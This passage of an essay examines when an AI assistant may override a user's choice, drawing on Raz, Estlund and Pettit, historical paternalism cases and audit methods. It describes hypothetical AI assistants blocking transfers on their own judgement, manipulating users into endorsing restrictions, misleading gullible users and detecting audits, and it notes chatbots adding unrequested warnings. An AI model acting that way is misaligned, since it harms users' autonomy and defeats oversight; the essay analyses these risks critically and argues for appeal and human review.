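Knowing what would help someone does not determine who may impose it. Suppose the saver's assistant is right that the transfer would harm her, and a day's delay is the mildest measure that would work. Her neighbour, an accountant, might make the same forecast from the same accounts, but he would have no right to freeze her money.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes theoretical authorities, who give people reasons to believe something, from practical authorities, who give them reasons to act. A doctor giving a diagnosis is a theoretical authority, and a court issuing an order is a practical one. AI systems may become theoretical authorities on most subjects. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) favours a definition that requires only that a person correctly believes the authority knows more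 about the subject than she does. The saver could correctly believe this of her assistant and still be free to ignore its advice. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) calls the step from detecting more to having the right to choose a logical leap, and traces it to Plato's philosopher-kings.

### Raz's case for obeying a better judge

The philosopher Joseph Raz made the best-known argument that better judgement can create practical authority. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks why anyone should ever subject her will to someone else's. His answer, the *service conception*, is that a legitimate authority serves the people it directs. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out its requirements, which are roughly these:

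1. People follow the reasons they already have better by obeying the authority than by judging for themselves.
2. In the matter at hand, following those reasons well is more important than deciding for oneself.
3. People can find out that both of these things are true.

Placani's example is a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. The board has already weighed safety against fun, and its rule replaces those considerations, so members don't have to weigh them again. But the board has no authority over the members' marriages. Raz's test applies person by person and subject by subject, and he doubted that any state has authority over everyone on every subject.

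The argument that authority is justified when obeying it helps people follow their own reasons better gives governments only limited authority, but it seems to allow a very capable AI to direct most of people's lives. If the AI judged investments, diets and careers better than any human, everyone, including experts such as doctors, would follow their own reasons better by obeying it.

Raz's exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly rules out some of this. Government psychologists might choose better friends for a man called Alf than he would, but it would still be better for Alf to choose. The same presumably goes for marriage and religion. The exception gives little protection where people mainly want the right answer, such as the dose of a medicine. The saver's transfer falls in between, and Placani argues that people may have no way to compare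 the value of a better result with the value of deciding. The exception therefore has the same problem as any attempt to put a value on autonomy.

The requirement that people can know an authority is legitimate is probably a stronger obstacle. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies this requirement to a superintelligent AI with a limited role in government. On Raz's account, people must be able to compare the AI's record with what would have happened without it, but they don't have to understand its reasoning. Legislators can make this comparison roughly for a central bank, partly by checking inflation against the target. Rost expects it to become very difficult if an AI is far more capable than its overseers. The AI's actions would change the conditions they need for the comparison, and it could anticipate and influence the measures they use to judge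 it.

The comparison should still work for narrow tasks that recur often. A hospital could randomly assign patients to doses chosen by an AI or by doctors, and count how many recover in each group. A decision someone makes only once, like the saver's, provides no such record. Raz's account could therefore support AI authority over drug doses long before it supported AI authority over how people live.

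Even if an AI met all of Raz's requirements, it might not have the right to override anyone. The philosopher Stephen Darwall imagines a client who would do better by following her financial adviser's instructions, yet it seems wrong to say that the adviser may demand her obedience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz could reply that she is free not to pursue money, or that it is more important for her to decide this herself. Raz also held that people can have a duty to follow an authority's directives without the authority having a right to their obedience. None of these replies would give the adviser the right to block a transfer the client wants to make.

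*Against Deference to Authority* argues that people would do better to obey the state out of an automatic habit they can still break than to defer to it completely. If the same is true of AI, the saver should usually take her assistant's advice without checking it, but keep the power to refuse, which an override takes away.

### Estlund's reply: expertise does not make a boss

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this entitles them to rule. He calls inferring authority from expertise the *expert/boss fallacy*, and asks in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" For example, a doctor knows more than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

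Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis. Estlund argues as follows:

1. A justification for ruling people must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. Some views don't count, such as the belief that one race may rule another.
2. Reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. If knowing the truth were enough, whoever had the true religion could rule everyone who doubted it.
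3. Expertise therefore cannot justify rule, even when it is real.

Estlund thinks democracy has authority because it is fair and because discussion and voting tend to produce better decisions than chance, which people with any reasonable point of view can accept. Fairness alone wouldn't be enough, since tossing a coin would be just as fair. He compares democracy to a jury trial, where a jailer who privately thinks the jury made a mistake still may not release the prisoner.

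Advanced AI could weaken the second step of this argument. Computers can check an AI's mathematical proofs, and anyone can count a chess program's wins, so reasonable people might agree that an AI is the expert on many factual questions. They would probably still disagree about whether a longer life is worth giving up a pleasure or a religious duty. Paternalistic overrides usually depend on such value judgements as well as on forecasts of what will happen.

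The economist Bryan Caplan replied in Cato Unbound (2006) that "because I know best" is a better claim to rule than "because there are more of us". Thomas Mulligan argues that Estlund's standard would also defeat democracy and every other plausible form of government. These objections show that majority rule also needs a justification, but they don't show that expertise is enough to justify rule.

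*Authority and Expertise* reaches a conclusion similar to Estlund's with a different argument. In a society with diverse values, people who have reason to obey an expert at all will often have reason to obey different experts, so no expert has general authority. The same could be true of rival AI systems if they gave conflicting advice, but the argument would be much weaker if every capable system agreed.

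### Pettit's kind master

The political philosopher Philip Pettit asks whether people have any control over those who could interfere with them. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) explains that, for Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices "with impunity and at will". A slave whose kind master never gives him an order is still unfree, because the master could start tomorrow. The slave will probably also take care not to displease him. Pettit therefore thinks people are free only if their options are open and no one could close them with little difficulty or penalty.

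Suppose the maker of the saver's assistant can change overnight which transfers it blocks, and nobody can make the company reverse the change. On Pettit's account, the company dominates her even if the assistant has never refused her anything. A spending limit that she set and can remove does not dominate her, even though it sometimes stops her. Someone who thinks that only actual interference makes people unfree would reply that an unused power does her no harm. But she can't be sure it will stay unused, and she may start avoiding requests she thinks the assistant would block.

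Hamilton applies the theory to targeted advertising and social media. A man shopping for an engagement ring, for example, may browse privately so that advertisements on other devices don't spoil the surprise. He has changed his behaviour although nobody interfered with him. This is fairly weak evidence of domination, because he can easily protect himself. Hamilton argues more convincingly that users have little means of holding the companies behind these algorithms to account.

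Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that automated government could reduce domination because an algorithm has no will of its own, removes officials' discretion, and is not affected by hunger or pride. They add, and Hamilton agrees, that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, citizens must have equal influence over the bank's officials, or the algorithm may just carry out its creators' will. The claim that an algorithm has no will of its own fits a fixed formula better than an AI that pursues its own goals.

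On Pettit's account, even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent ruler would dominate people who could not effectively contest its decisions. Rost doubts that better institutions alone can solve this problem, because contesting a decision requires some ability to tell when it is arbitrary.

### When an AI's limits coerce its users

Pettit's account raises the question of whether companies may set rules for their products. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask when an AI's built-in limits coerce its users. Their example is a personal assistant that refuses to buy meat. A user who can easily buy it herself, or through another assistant, is no more coerced than the customer of a vegan supermarket. She may be coerced if shopping without that assistant is impossible or very difficult. In that case, the main coercers are the people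 who chose the limit, with the AI as their instrument.

On this view, the saver's assistant does not coerce her by refusing a transfer that she can easily make on her bank's website. But people can't always leave as easily as the example suggests. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) points out that opting out of the digital world requires such large personal sacrifices that it isn't a reasonable alternative. An assistant that has managed someone's affairs for ten years may also be hard to replace.

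Some researchers argue that letting the people affected choose an AI's rules would prevent illegitimate coercion. Steingrüber and Baum say that they would have to show four things:

- an AI's limits can coerce its users;
- this coercion would be unjustified without democratic approval;
- a democratic process can justify it;
- rules chosen by experts could not avoid the problem.

A democratic process needs rules, such as equal votes, and some people may reasonably reject those rules. People with very different values may also agree on too little to regulate an AI. If experts set the limits instead, they could avoid much coercion by ensuring that users can always choose between systems with different limits. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that some uses of AI may need a mixture of expert judgement and public participation, with safeguards against monopolies and against systems whose values are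 too similar.

People also defend democratic rules by arguing that large groups make good decisions. Condorcet's jury theorem gives one version of this argument. If each voter independently has a 51 percent chance of being right, a majority of 1,001 voters is right about 74 percent of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 98 percent. But if voters all took their opinions from the same AI, their judgements would no longer be independent, and the majority would be right only as often as the AI was.

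### Moral standing and public acceptance

Philosophers such as Raz and Estlund call an authority "legitimate" if it has the moral right to rule, while many social scientists call it legitimate if people *believe* it has that right. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses the second sense and argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy if the public did not accept its power.

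An authority can have either kind of legitimacy without the other. Abiri cites research in China which found that orderly legal procedures made online censorship seem more legitimate to respondents, even without independent courts or guaranteed rights. The finding reflects public opinion and doesn't show that the censorship was right. Conversely, people may distrust a fair and useful rule because they can't see who wrote it.

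The distinction matters especially for AI because a system that influences opinion could be part of the reason people accept it, much as the saver's assistant could make her grateful. Acceptance is still useful in practice because people cooperate more readily with rules they consider rightful. Acceptance is better evidence of moral standing when people have heard opposing arguments and could have withdrawn their support.

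Abiri's main concern is that private companies, including those that write rules for AI models, exercise public power without public authorship. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about content, may make those decisions fairer, but it can't explain why Meta should hold so much power over public speech. Abiri proposes three principles:

- *Integration*: institutions that people already recognise as authoritative, such as legislatures and regulators, should adopt the rules.
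- *Familiarity*: the rules and the reasons for them should be public, stable and easy to understand.
- *Contestation*: people should be able to get an impartial review, with a deadline and a remedy.

One way to apply them is what Abiri calls *public constitutional AI*, in which a public body adopts the principles that govern a model and regularly renews them. Abiri would reserve this for systems that significantly affect speech, opportunities or legal decisions, and would let countries add local rules to a model used worldwide. In the saver's case, this might mean a published rule on blocked transfers, a short explanation of the refusal, and a review that could release her money.

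The proposal draws mostly on research about courts, government agencies and social media, which is only indirect evidence of how people would respond to AI. Abiri warns that companies may publish rules and hold consultations that change very little. A public rule can also be unjust to a minority. A democratically approved ban on risky investments would have a better claim to authority than one imposed by a company, but a saver could still object that the choice was hers.

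### Comparing the three deciders

The table compares an elected government, a company whose model has hundreds of millions of users, and an AI system that overrides people on its own judgement.

| | Elected government | Company | AI on its own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Voters can remove it and courts can review its decisions | Regulators and courts can restrain it, but users have no vote on its rules | Depends on whether people can understand, correct and stop it |
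| Knowledge | Broad, but usually limited about individuals | Detailed knowledge of its users | Potentially the best, but hard for people to check |
| Conflict of interest | Re-election, pressure groups and the convenience of control | Profit, lawsuits and keeping users | No need for votes or a salary, but possibly its maker's interests or unintended goals |
| Ease of exit | Low, because leaving usually means emigrating | High if different rivals exist, low if everyone needs its model | As easy as leaving its operator, or impossible if it has public authority |

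A government's main weakness is that people can't easily leave. The philosopher David Hume compared a citizen to a man who was carried onto a ship and can escape the captain's orders only by jumping into a stormy sea. Staying aboard does not show that he consents. Governments therefore need elections, courts and published laws in a way that a small company with many competitors does not.

Elected governments already delegate some decisions to experts, such as central bankers. Central banks publish minutes and answer legislators' questions, and politicians can replace their leaders. Rost notes that these checks work separately, so a bank that explains itself badly may still have to answer to a legislature. With a vastly more capable AI, these checks could all fail at once, because each depends on people's ability to judge the AI's performance.

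Courts have also tried to separate advice from authority. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial program's estimate of whether a defendant would reoffend, but required warnings about its limits and barred judges from letting it determine the sentence. This works only if judges can form their own opinion. If an AI were usually right and judges couldn't follow its reasoning, they might approve whatever it recommended. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues similarly that voters' support for an authority is supposed to be conditional, but that few would feel qualified to resist a judgement they regarded as superintelligent.

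A company may know much more about the saver than the government does, and she can leave it more easily, but it can also profit from overriding her choice. It should therefore have more freedom to refuse to help her than to stop her from acting elsewhere, provided it refuses openly and she has alternatives. If its model became the only practical way to move money, its rules would need public approval and rights of appeal, as laws do.

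When an AI overrides someone's choice on its own judgement, it may still be carrying out a company's decision, because someone chose its training and can usually change it. Using an AI may therefore not avoid the conflicts of interest that politicians and companies have. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* warns that entrusting government to AI would concentrate the power to correct mistakes among developers and operators. If nobody could change the system, the conflict of interest might shrink, but so would accountability.

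Moving power from one decider to another can also create new dangers. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn that AGI could give states unprecedented powers of surveillance, or let private groups become so powerful that governments lose their authority. Checking every citizen's spending for mistakes would add to the danger of state surveillance if the government did it, and to the danger of governments losing authority if it were left entirely to a few companies.

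Some overrides need no special authority. Any bystander may pull Mill's man back from the unsafe bridge, and an AI could hold a payment for an hour if the saver seemed to be on the phone with a fraudster. An override needs more authorisation the longer it lasts, the more people it affects and the harder it is to escape. A bank can justify a one-day delay if its customers have clear notice and a real choice of other banks. A permanent ban at every bank should come from a legislature, and courts should be able to review it. An AI acting alone has the weakest claim to impose a delay that long or a ban, so when its hour is up it should pass the case to a person who can hear the saver's objections and take responsibility for the decision.

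## Telling protection from control

A government or company with the authority to override people can use it for its own ends and call the result protection. An override is *protective* to the extent that it serves the person's own good, and *controlling* to the extent that it serves someone else or keeps her dependent on the decider. Many overrides do both. The decider's sincerity is weak evidence of protection, because people have run cruel systems while honestly believing they were helping. Better evidence includes what the decider does, who benefits, and what happens to people who object.

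### Four historical cases

According to Blakemore, in *Trial Goes Full Circle*, Britain's law requiring drivers and front-seat passengers to wear seat belts took effect on 31 January 1983 for a three-year trial. Under the clause behind it, printed in the parliamentary record Hansard (1981), the rules would expire unless both Houses of Parliament voted to keep them. In January 1986 MPs voted by a large majority to make them permanent.

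In 1903 Oregon barred women from working more than ten hours a day in laundries, factories and some other workplaces. The Supreme Court Historical Society's *Muller v. Oregon* recounts that two years later a foreman at Curt Muller's laundry in Portland made an employee, Emma Gotcher, work overtime. A court fined Muller, who argued that the law interfered with women's freedom to make their own contracts. The U.S. Supreme Court had recently struck down a similar limit for bakers because it violated men's freedom of contract, but in *Muller v. Oregon* (1908) it unanimously upheld the limit for women.

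The Parliament of Western Australia's *Aborigines Act, 1905* set up a department to promote the welfare of Aboriginal people. The Act also made an official called the Chief Protector the legal guardian of every Aboriginal child under 16. A minister could send most Aboriginal people to a reserve and keep them there, and anyone who refused to go committed a crime. Employers needed a permit to hire Aboriginal workers, and an Aboriginal woman needed the Chief Protector's written permission to marry a non-Aboriginal man. Find & Connect's *Aborigines Act 1905, Western Australia* says that the Act governed Aboriginal lives until its repeal in 1964.

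In *Psychiatry as a Tool of Repression Against Dissidents in the USSR*, van Voren (2011) concludes from archives and human rights groups' records that the Soviet authorities confined thousands of dissenters in psychiatric hospitals. A common diagnosis was "sluggish schizophrenia", which doctors could give to people who behaved almost normally. Its symptoms could include "reform delusions", "struggle for the truth" and "perseverance".

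### Seven tests

*Does the stated reason fit what the decider does?* If a restriction protects people, its scope, length and exceptions should follow the danger. The seat-belt clause exempted drivers who were reversing and anyone whose doctor certified that a belt was medically inadvisable, which makes sense if the aim is safety. The length of Soviet psychiatric confinement followed the criminal code instead. The dissident psychiatrist Anatoly Koryagin examined 17 victims or potential victims and noticed that people accused of slandering the state usually stayed in hospital about three years, the maximum prison term for that offence, while those accused of anti-Soviet agitation stayed seven years or more. Van Voren also quotes a hospital director in Tomsk who told his staff in 1971 to expect many patients between 4 and 7 November, around the anniversary of the revolution, and to admit them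 all with paranoid schizophrenia. But a poor fit can also come from incompetence or political compromise, and a clever controller will pick a reason that fits.

*Who gains?* The gain may be money, labour, votes or convenience, and it matters whether the decider would still act without it. Western Australia's Act required employers to promise Aboriginal workers such things as food, clothing, blankets and medicine, but not a wage. Workers who quit without their employer's consent committed an offence. The WA Government's *Aboriginal Stolen Wages Class Action* acknowledges that government policies left many Aboriginal people with little or no pay between 1936 and 1972, particularly in the Kimberley region, on pastoral stations and in state institutions. This test can mislead in both directions, because a bank that stops a fraud saves money for itself as well as the customer, and a zealot may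 ruin someone's life without gaining anything.

*Would the person endorse the decision if she were informed and free of the decider's influence?* The best evidence is what people say before the decider has power over them, or after they have left. The Australian Human Rights Commission describes how Prinsep, the Chief Protector, tried to persuade Aboriginal mothers to send their children to institutions. Most refused. In 1902 he complained that "the natural affections of the mothers" stood in the way, and he proposed a power to take children without consent.

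Obedience is limited evidence of endorsement, since people may obey only to avoid a penalty. Hansard's *Seat Belts*, the record of a 1986 debate, reports that the share of front-seat occupants wearing belts had never exceeded 40 percent before belts became compulsory, and rose to about 95 percent immediately afterwards. The transport minister called this wholehearted acceptance, but drivers faced a fine of up to £50 for not complying. He also said that the police found the law almost entirely self-enforcing, which is stronger evidence of acceptance. Refusal can also mislead, since some people who reject help in a crisis are later glad they received it.

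*Does the person's ability to choose grow or shrink?* A reviewer can list the decisions the person controls before and after the override, and check whether whoever imposed it has a plan to return the ones it took away. The 1905 Act restricted decisions about work, residence, marriage and the custody of children. A minister could exempt someone but could revoke the exemption at any time. The limit on working hours in *Muller* had mixed effects, because it left women time for other things but took away their power to agree to a longer day.

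It is a warning sign when nothing could ever end the justification for overriding someone's choices. The U.S. Supreme Court argued that even a woman with complete legal equality would still look to men for protection, so no improvement in women's position could have ended the justification. Similarly, Soviet psychiatry treated a patient's continued insistence that he was right as a symptom, called perseverance. But some good protection also fails this test. A carer for someone with advancing dementia may take over more decisions every year without wanting to control that person.

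*Does the decider treat people in similar positions alike?* This test compares people who face the same risk. A 12-hour shift could exhaust a male baker or a female laundry worker, but the Supreme Court let Oregon limit her hours after refusing to let New York limit his. The result depends on who counts as similar. Ivan Lawrence, a Conservative MP who opposed the seat-belt law, asked in 1981 why the state should single out motorists when it left boxers, rock climbers and potholers alone. Supporters could answer, as Dworkin does, that wearing a belt burdens a driver far less than a ban would burden a climber. Equal treatment can also be oppressive, as when a state forces everyone to attend the same church.

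*Can people appeal to someone independent?* The answer depends on who appoints the reviewer, what evidence the reviewer sees, and whether the reviewer can reverse the decision. A psychiatrist in Tashkent examined the dissident general Pyotr Grigorenko and found him sane. The authorities then flew Grigorenko to Moscow, where the Serbski Institute declared him mentally ill. Lower clinics had to follow a higher institution's diagnosis, so a second opinion from one of them could not help him. In Western Australia, the Act gave people no appeal against removal to a reserve. If the state prosecuted someone for refusing to go, the court had to assume the minister had ordered the move unless the accused proved otherwise.

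A real right of appeal can still fail the people it should help. *Muller* reached an independent court, but the employer brought the appeal. He had his own interest in longer shifts, and the women were not parties to the case.

*Does the measure lapse unless evidence renews it?* A reviewer should check whether it has an end date, who has to produce the evidence, and whether anyone has ever refused a renewal. Western Australia's Act limited permits to employ Aboriginal workers to 12 months but set no end date for guardianship or the power of removal. Under Britain's seat-belt law, by contrast, drivers would regain their choice unless Parliament acted. Most good laws would fail this test because they have no expiry date, and a bad law could pass it if renewal is a formality.

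### What separates the cases

| Test | British seat belts | *Muller v. Oregon* | Western Australia's 1905 Act | Soviet psychiatry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason fits practice | Mostly | Partly, since long shifts also harmed men | Poorly | No |
| Who gains | Mainly people in front seats | Overworked women, and in the Court's words "all" | Employers and officials, at great cost to Aboriginal people | The ruling party |
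| Informed endorsement | Probable | Uncertain, since Oregon's women could not vote | No | No |
| Ability to choose | Almost unchanged | Mixed | Shrank in most parts of life | Shrank drastically |
| Like cases alike | Mostly | No | No, since ancestry decided | No, since politics decided |
| Independent appeal | Yes | Yes, though the employer used it | None against removal | None that worked |
| Lapses without evidence | Yes, after three years | No | No | No |

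Four tests clearly separate the seat-belt law from the Australian and Soviet regimes: who gains, whether people endorse the rule when informed, how it affects their ability to choose, and whether they can appeal to someone independent. The expiry test is less useful for telling protection from control because it groups *Muller* with the Soviet hospitals, but it does force deciders to review their decisions.

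The stated reasons alone would not distinguish any of the cases, because all four deciders claimed to be acting for someone's welfare. Judging motives would not distinguish them either. The Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission's *Bringing them Home* (1997), the report of a national inquiry into the removal of Aboriginal children, opens its chapter on Western Australia with the remark that "the white people mean well, but they have so little understanding". The Los Angeles Times' *Glasnost in Psychiatry* argues that many Soviet psychiatrists believed their diagnoses. Some healthy dissidents were still hospitalised in 1987 and 1988, even though each such case embarrassed the government abroad and could bring the doctors trouble. In the 1990s the Ukrainian psychiatrist Ada Korotenko took part in a study of 60 former victims, found that colleagues and friends had signed the original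 diagnoses, and realised that she could have written them herself.

*Muller* is the most instructive case because the tests give conflicting results. The Oregon History Project's *State May Limit Woman's Work* cites the historian Nancy Woloch, who found that contemporaries regarded the decision as "altruistic, humane, and democratic". The law protected women from exhausting shifts, and it may have helped them out of a collective trap in which each accepted long hours because her employer could replace her. Its failure on equal treatment suggests giving men the same protection and dropping the argument that women are permanently dependent, rather than letting laundries work women for 14 hours. A failed test can therefore be a reason to repair a measure as well as to abolish it.

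Most readers already know which of these regimes they condemn, so the table can't show that the tests would have worked without hindsight. But in two cases, much of the evidence was public from the start. The text of Oregon's law left men out, and the text of the 1905 Act made an exemption revocable at will. The Soviet case was harder because the hospital files looked like ordinary medicine.

### What an AI decider does to the tests

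Most of these tests depend on evidence that used to be hard to fake. Suppose a bank wants to keep its customers' deposits and gives a saver's AI assistant the power to block her transfers. The assistant has ten years of her messages. It can write a polite, specific reason for any refusal, citing a night when she worried about money or a purchase she regretted, and an equally good reason for letting the transfer through. A well-written reason is therefore little evidence of whether the assistant is protecting her or the bank's deposits.

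Abiri cites research on procedural justice which found that people more readily accept decisions, even unfavourable ones, when authorities give reasons they can understand. This is a good argument for explaining decisions honestly, but it also means that a system skilled at explaining could get people to accept refusals they ought to challenge.

The assistant can also produce the endorsement that the bank later cites as proof of good intentions. It might praise customers for staying cautious, show them stories about failed companies, and ask their opinion of the blocks when they feel relieved. The bank can also get endorsement without persuading anyone, by surveying only the customers who stay. Suppose it starts with 100 customers, 40 leave in anger, and 54 of the remaining 60 approve of the blocks. The bank can truthfully report 90 percent approval among its customers, although only 54 percent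 of the original group approve.

Equal treatment also becomes harder to check. When a system knows thousands of facts about each customer, it can always find a difference between the saver and her neighbour to cite as a reason for treating them differently. An appeal gives her little protection if a copy of the same system hears it, nor does an expiry date help much if the system writes the evidence for renewal.

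People can mistake control for protection without anyone lying. Sluggish schizophrenia was a standard Soviet diagnosis before doctors applied it to dissidents, and they used it routinely on other patients. It was broad enough to include almost anyone who was unusual and persistent. A bank could make the same mistake in good faith if it trained its assistant to treat customers who ignore a warning as "financially vulnerable", because the assistant would then take every serious disagreement as evidence of vulnerability.

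### Countermeasures

One remedy is to record people's preferences before the system can influence them. When the saver opens her account, she could state which losses she would want the assistant to prevent and what she would consider a good reason to change her mind. An organisation independent of the bank would keep the record so that nobody could edit it later. If she approves of the blocks two years later, a reviewer can check the record to see whether she has moved towards the bank's view. A change would not prove manipulation, since people learn, and her earlier preferences do not bind her permanently.

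A comparison group shows how much of the change the system caused. Suppose a survey finds that 30 percent of a bank's customers want it to block risky transfers. The bank then gives the assistant to a random half of its customers. A year later, 70 percent of customers with the assistant want the blocks, compared with 35 percent of those without it.

1. The first group's approval rose by 40 percentage points.
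2. The other group's approval rose by 5 points, perhaps because of news about failed companies.
3. The difference, 35 points, is the best estimate of the assistant's effect.

These figures are invented, and the 35 points might come from flattery or from sound information about risk. To tell which, someone has to read what the assistant told people and apply the tests of whether a preference is the person's own. The survey also has to include customers who have closed their accounts. People in a comparison group go without any real protection the system offers, which is easiest to defend while nobody knows whether the protection works. If nearly everyone grows up with AI advice, there may be no unexposed people left to compare, which is a reason to introduce such systems in stages and measure their effects early.

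Outside auditors need to choose what they inspect. *Soviet Psychiatry and Human Rights* describes how an official American delegation in 1989 selected the patients it wanted to interview and named the four hospitals it would visit only a week before it arrived, which left little time to stage anything for the visit. According to the Los Angeles Times, the delegation found no mental illness, by widely accepted Western criteria, in half of the patients it re-examined. Human rights groups had already identified these patients as dissidents, so the figure can't be generalized to all Soviet patients.

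The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Psychiatric Abuses Have Been Cut, Team Says* reports that the delegation also found hospitals giving antipsychotic drugs for "delusions of reformism" and using a drug that causes severe pain and fever as a punishment. The Soviet government replied that the Americans had believed whatever patients told them. An auditor can answer that kind of objection by comparing patients' testimony with treatment records and with the decisions other doctors make about similar patients.

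AI systems are in one way easier to audit than psychiatrists, because an auditor can run the same system on thousands of invented cases. Suppose she gives a bank's AI assistant 1,000 pairs of transfers that are identical except that one goes to the bank's own fund and the other to a rival's. The assistant blocks 30 of the transfers to the bank's fund and 90 of those to rivals. Differences in risk can't explain the extra 60, however persuasive the reason given for each refusal, because the auditor made the risks equal. This method works only if the system can't recognise a test. Random sampling could also miss harm to a small group of users. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users learned to mislead mainly the gullible ones, so auditors should look especially hard at the people who are easiest to mislead.

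Someone other than the party that overrides a choice should also measure the outcomes. In a World Health Organization study of schizophrenia, a computer program applied the same criteria to patients in several countries. It reclassified Moscow's cases as non-psychotic far more often than cases from anywhere else, which showed how broadly Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia without anyone having to prove bad faith.

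The seat-belt trial shows the value and limits of independent measurement. The government published its own evaluation and separately asked two professors at the London School of Economics, Durbin and Harvey, to analyse the figures. The minister reported that the law prevented at least 200 deaths and 7,000 serious injuries a year, after allowing for changes among rear passengers and pedestrians. In the 1986 debate Lawrence replied that deaths had risen by 27 percent among rear passengers, at least 14 percent among pedestrians and more than 40 percent among cyclists. He suggested that belted drivers took more risks, and that a campaign against drunk driving deserved some of the credit for the lives saved. Durbin and Harvey could not fully explain why the figures for deaths and for serious injuries differed among these groups.

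Lawrence also quoted doctors' evidence that the category of serious injury ran from a broken finger to total paralysis, so the choice of measure can decide whether a policy looks successful. An evaluator should choose the measures before seeing the results, and include harm to people the policy was not meant to affect. For the saver's assistant, that means counting good investments it prevented as well as losses.

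### Appeal, exit, expiry and review

Tests change little unless failing them has consequences. An appeal should be able to correct both the decision and the rule behind it, as Abiri proposes. If the saver shows that the assistant misread a company's accounts, the bank should release her money and find the other customers affected by the same error. A short, plain explanation helps her decide whether to appeal, but the reviewer needs more, including the data the assistant used and a record of what it did. Abiri points out that companies may keep a system's workings secret for commercial reasons even when people could understand them. A reviewer without access to those workings can check only whether the explanation sounds reasonable.

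People also need a way out that the decider doesn't control. Western Australia's exemption certificate was a poor one because the minister who granted it could revoke it. The Soviet authorities went further and treated the wish to leave as a sign of illness. A secret police report from 1969 listed people who had tried to escape the country among the dangerous mentally ill, along with someone who had proposed a council to supervise the Politburo. The saver has a real exit if she can move her money and records to another bank without the assistant's approval. Customers who leave also give regulators evidence that surveys of satisfied customers miss. Someone too ill or isolated to leave may need an advocate whom the decider neither chooses nor pays.

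An expiry date should put the burden on whoever wants to keep the restriction. The British seat-belt trial did this, but it had flaws. MPs could make the rules permanent or let them lapse, but they could not amend them or extend the trial. They debated for an hour and a half, late in the evening. Lawrence also complained that the transport department had never released an internal report on other countries' seat-belt laws. According to *New Scientist*, the report found no detectable drop in road deaths. A better clause would allow amendments, require the decider to publish unfavourable evidence, and set another review date after each renewal.

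Regular review matters most when the person can't easily ask for it. In 2008 a Los Angeles court placed the singer Britney Spears under a conservatorship, California's version of adult guardianship, which gave other people control of her money and much of her personal life. She went on recording and performing. In June 2021 she told the court that she hadn't known she could petition to end the conservatorship, and a judge ended it that November. Her case shows that a right to apply for release can go unused for years when nobody has to renew the restriction, though it is weak evidence about ordinary guardianships, which involve far less money and publicity.

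Mental health tribunals in England are independent of the hospitals and can order a patient's release, but they uphold most of the detentions they review. If a tribunal releases 10 patients out of 100, the doctors may have been right about the other 90, or the tribunal may be deferring to them. Doctors also release some patients between the application and the hearing, perhaps because a hearing is coming, and the tribunal's decisions don't include those releases. An independent panel could re-examine a random sample of patients without knowing the original decisions. If it agreed with the tribunal about nearly all of them, a low release rate would be less worrying.

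A review also needs someone who will act on it. In the 1950s a former patient, the party official Sergei Pisarev, campaigned against the political use of psychiatry, and the Communist Party's Central Committee appointed a group to investigate, which concluded that the abuse was real. Van Voren writes that the group's report was then left in a desk drawer. Reviews of a powerful AI system could also be ignored if they went only to the company or ministry that ran it. Reviewers should be able to publish their findings, and a court or regulator should be able to suspend the system.

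### When there is no time for safeguards

The strongest objection to these safeguards is that they cause deaths by delaying action. Someone who has swallowed poison can't wait for a tribunal, and a fraudster can empty an account in minutes. Slow procedures can be deadly in ordinary politics too. In 1981 the Labour MP David Ennals told the Commons that the current attempt to make seat belts compulsory was the eighth in ten years. If the government's later estimate was right, each year of delay led to about 200 deaths and 7,000 serious injuries. The objection would be stronger if an AI system could identify dangers years earlier than a legislature.

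Most safeguards can come after the first intervention. England's Mental Health Act 1983 lets a hospital hold a patient in an emergency on one doctor's recommendation, but the power lapses after 72 hours unless a second doctor supports the detention. The hospital can act immediately, and the patient doesn't have to prove anything to regain her freedom. Similarly, an AI assistant could hold a suspicious payment for one hour, and the hold would end automatically unless a human reviewer found good reason to extend it.

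Safeguards can also help protective laws pass sooner. Lawrence complained in 1986 that many MPs had voted for compulsory seat belts because they thought the law was an experiment. If he was right, the expiry date helped to end the years of delay, because doubters could vote for the law without making it permanent.

Urgency is also a convenient excuse for control. Before the 1980 Moscow Olympics, the head of the secret police reported that the authorities were putting mentally ill people with "aggressive intentions" into preventive isolation for the duration of the Games. An emergency power therefore needs a limit on repeated use, or whoever holds it could renew a one-hour hold every hour for a year. An independent reviewer should later examine every emergency override, including those nobody appealed, and publish how many were necessary.

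## Applying the steps to AI chatbots and companions

Most chatbots override people in smaller ways than freezing a bank account. A chatbot may refuse a request, add a warning the user didn't ask for or steer the conversation towards a crisis line. Its maker may also limit how long a customer can talk to it, or replace the model he is talking to. Anthropic and OpenAI publish the rules they want their models to follow in such cases.

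### The rules Anthropic and OpenAI give their models

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* for its model, Claude, in January 2026. In it, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives, even when they may harm themselves. If someone plans a legal but very dangerous activity, or a risky personal venture, Claude can express concern but should accept that the decision is theirs. The saver would normally get a warning, and then the transfer would go ahead.

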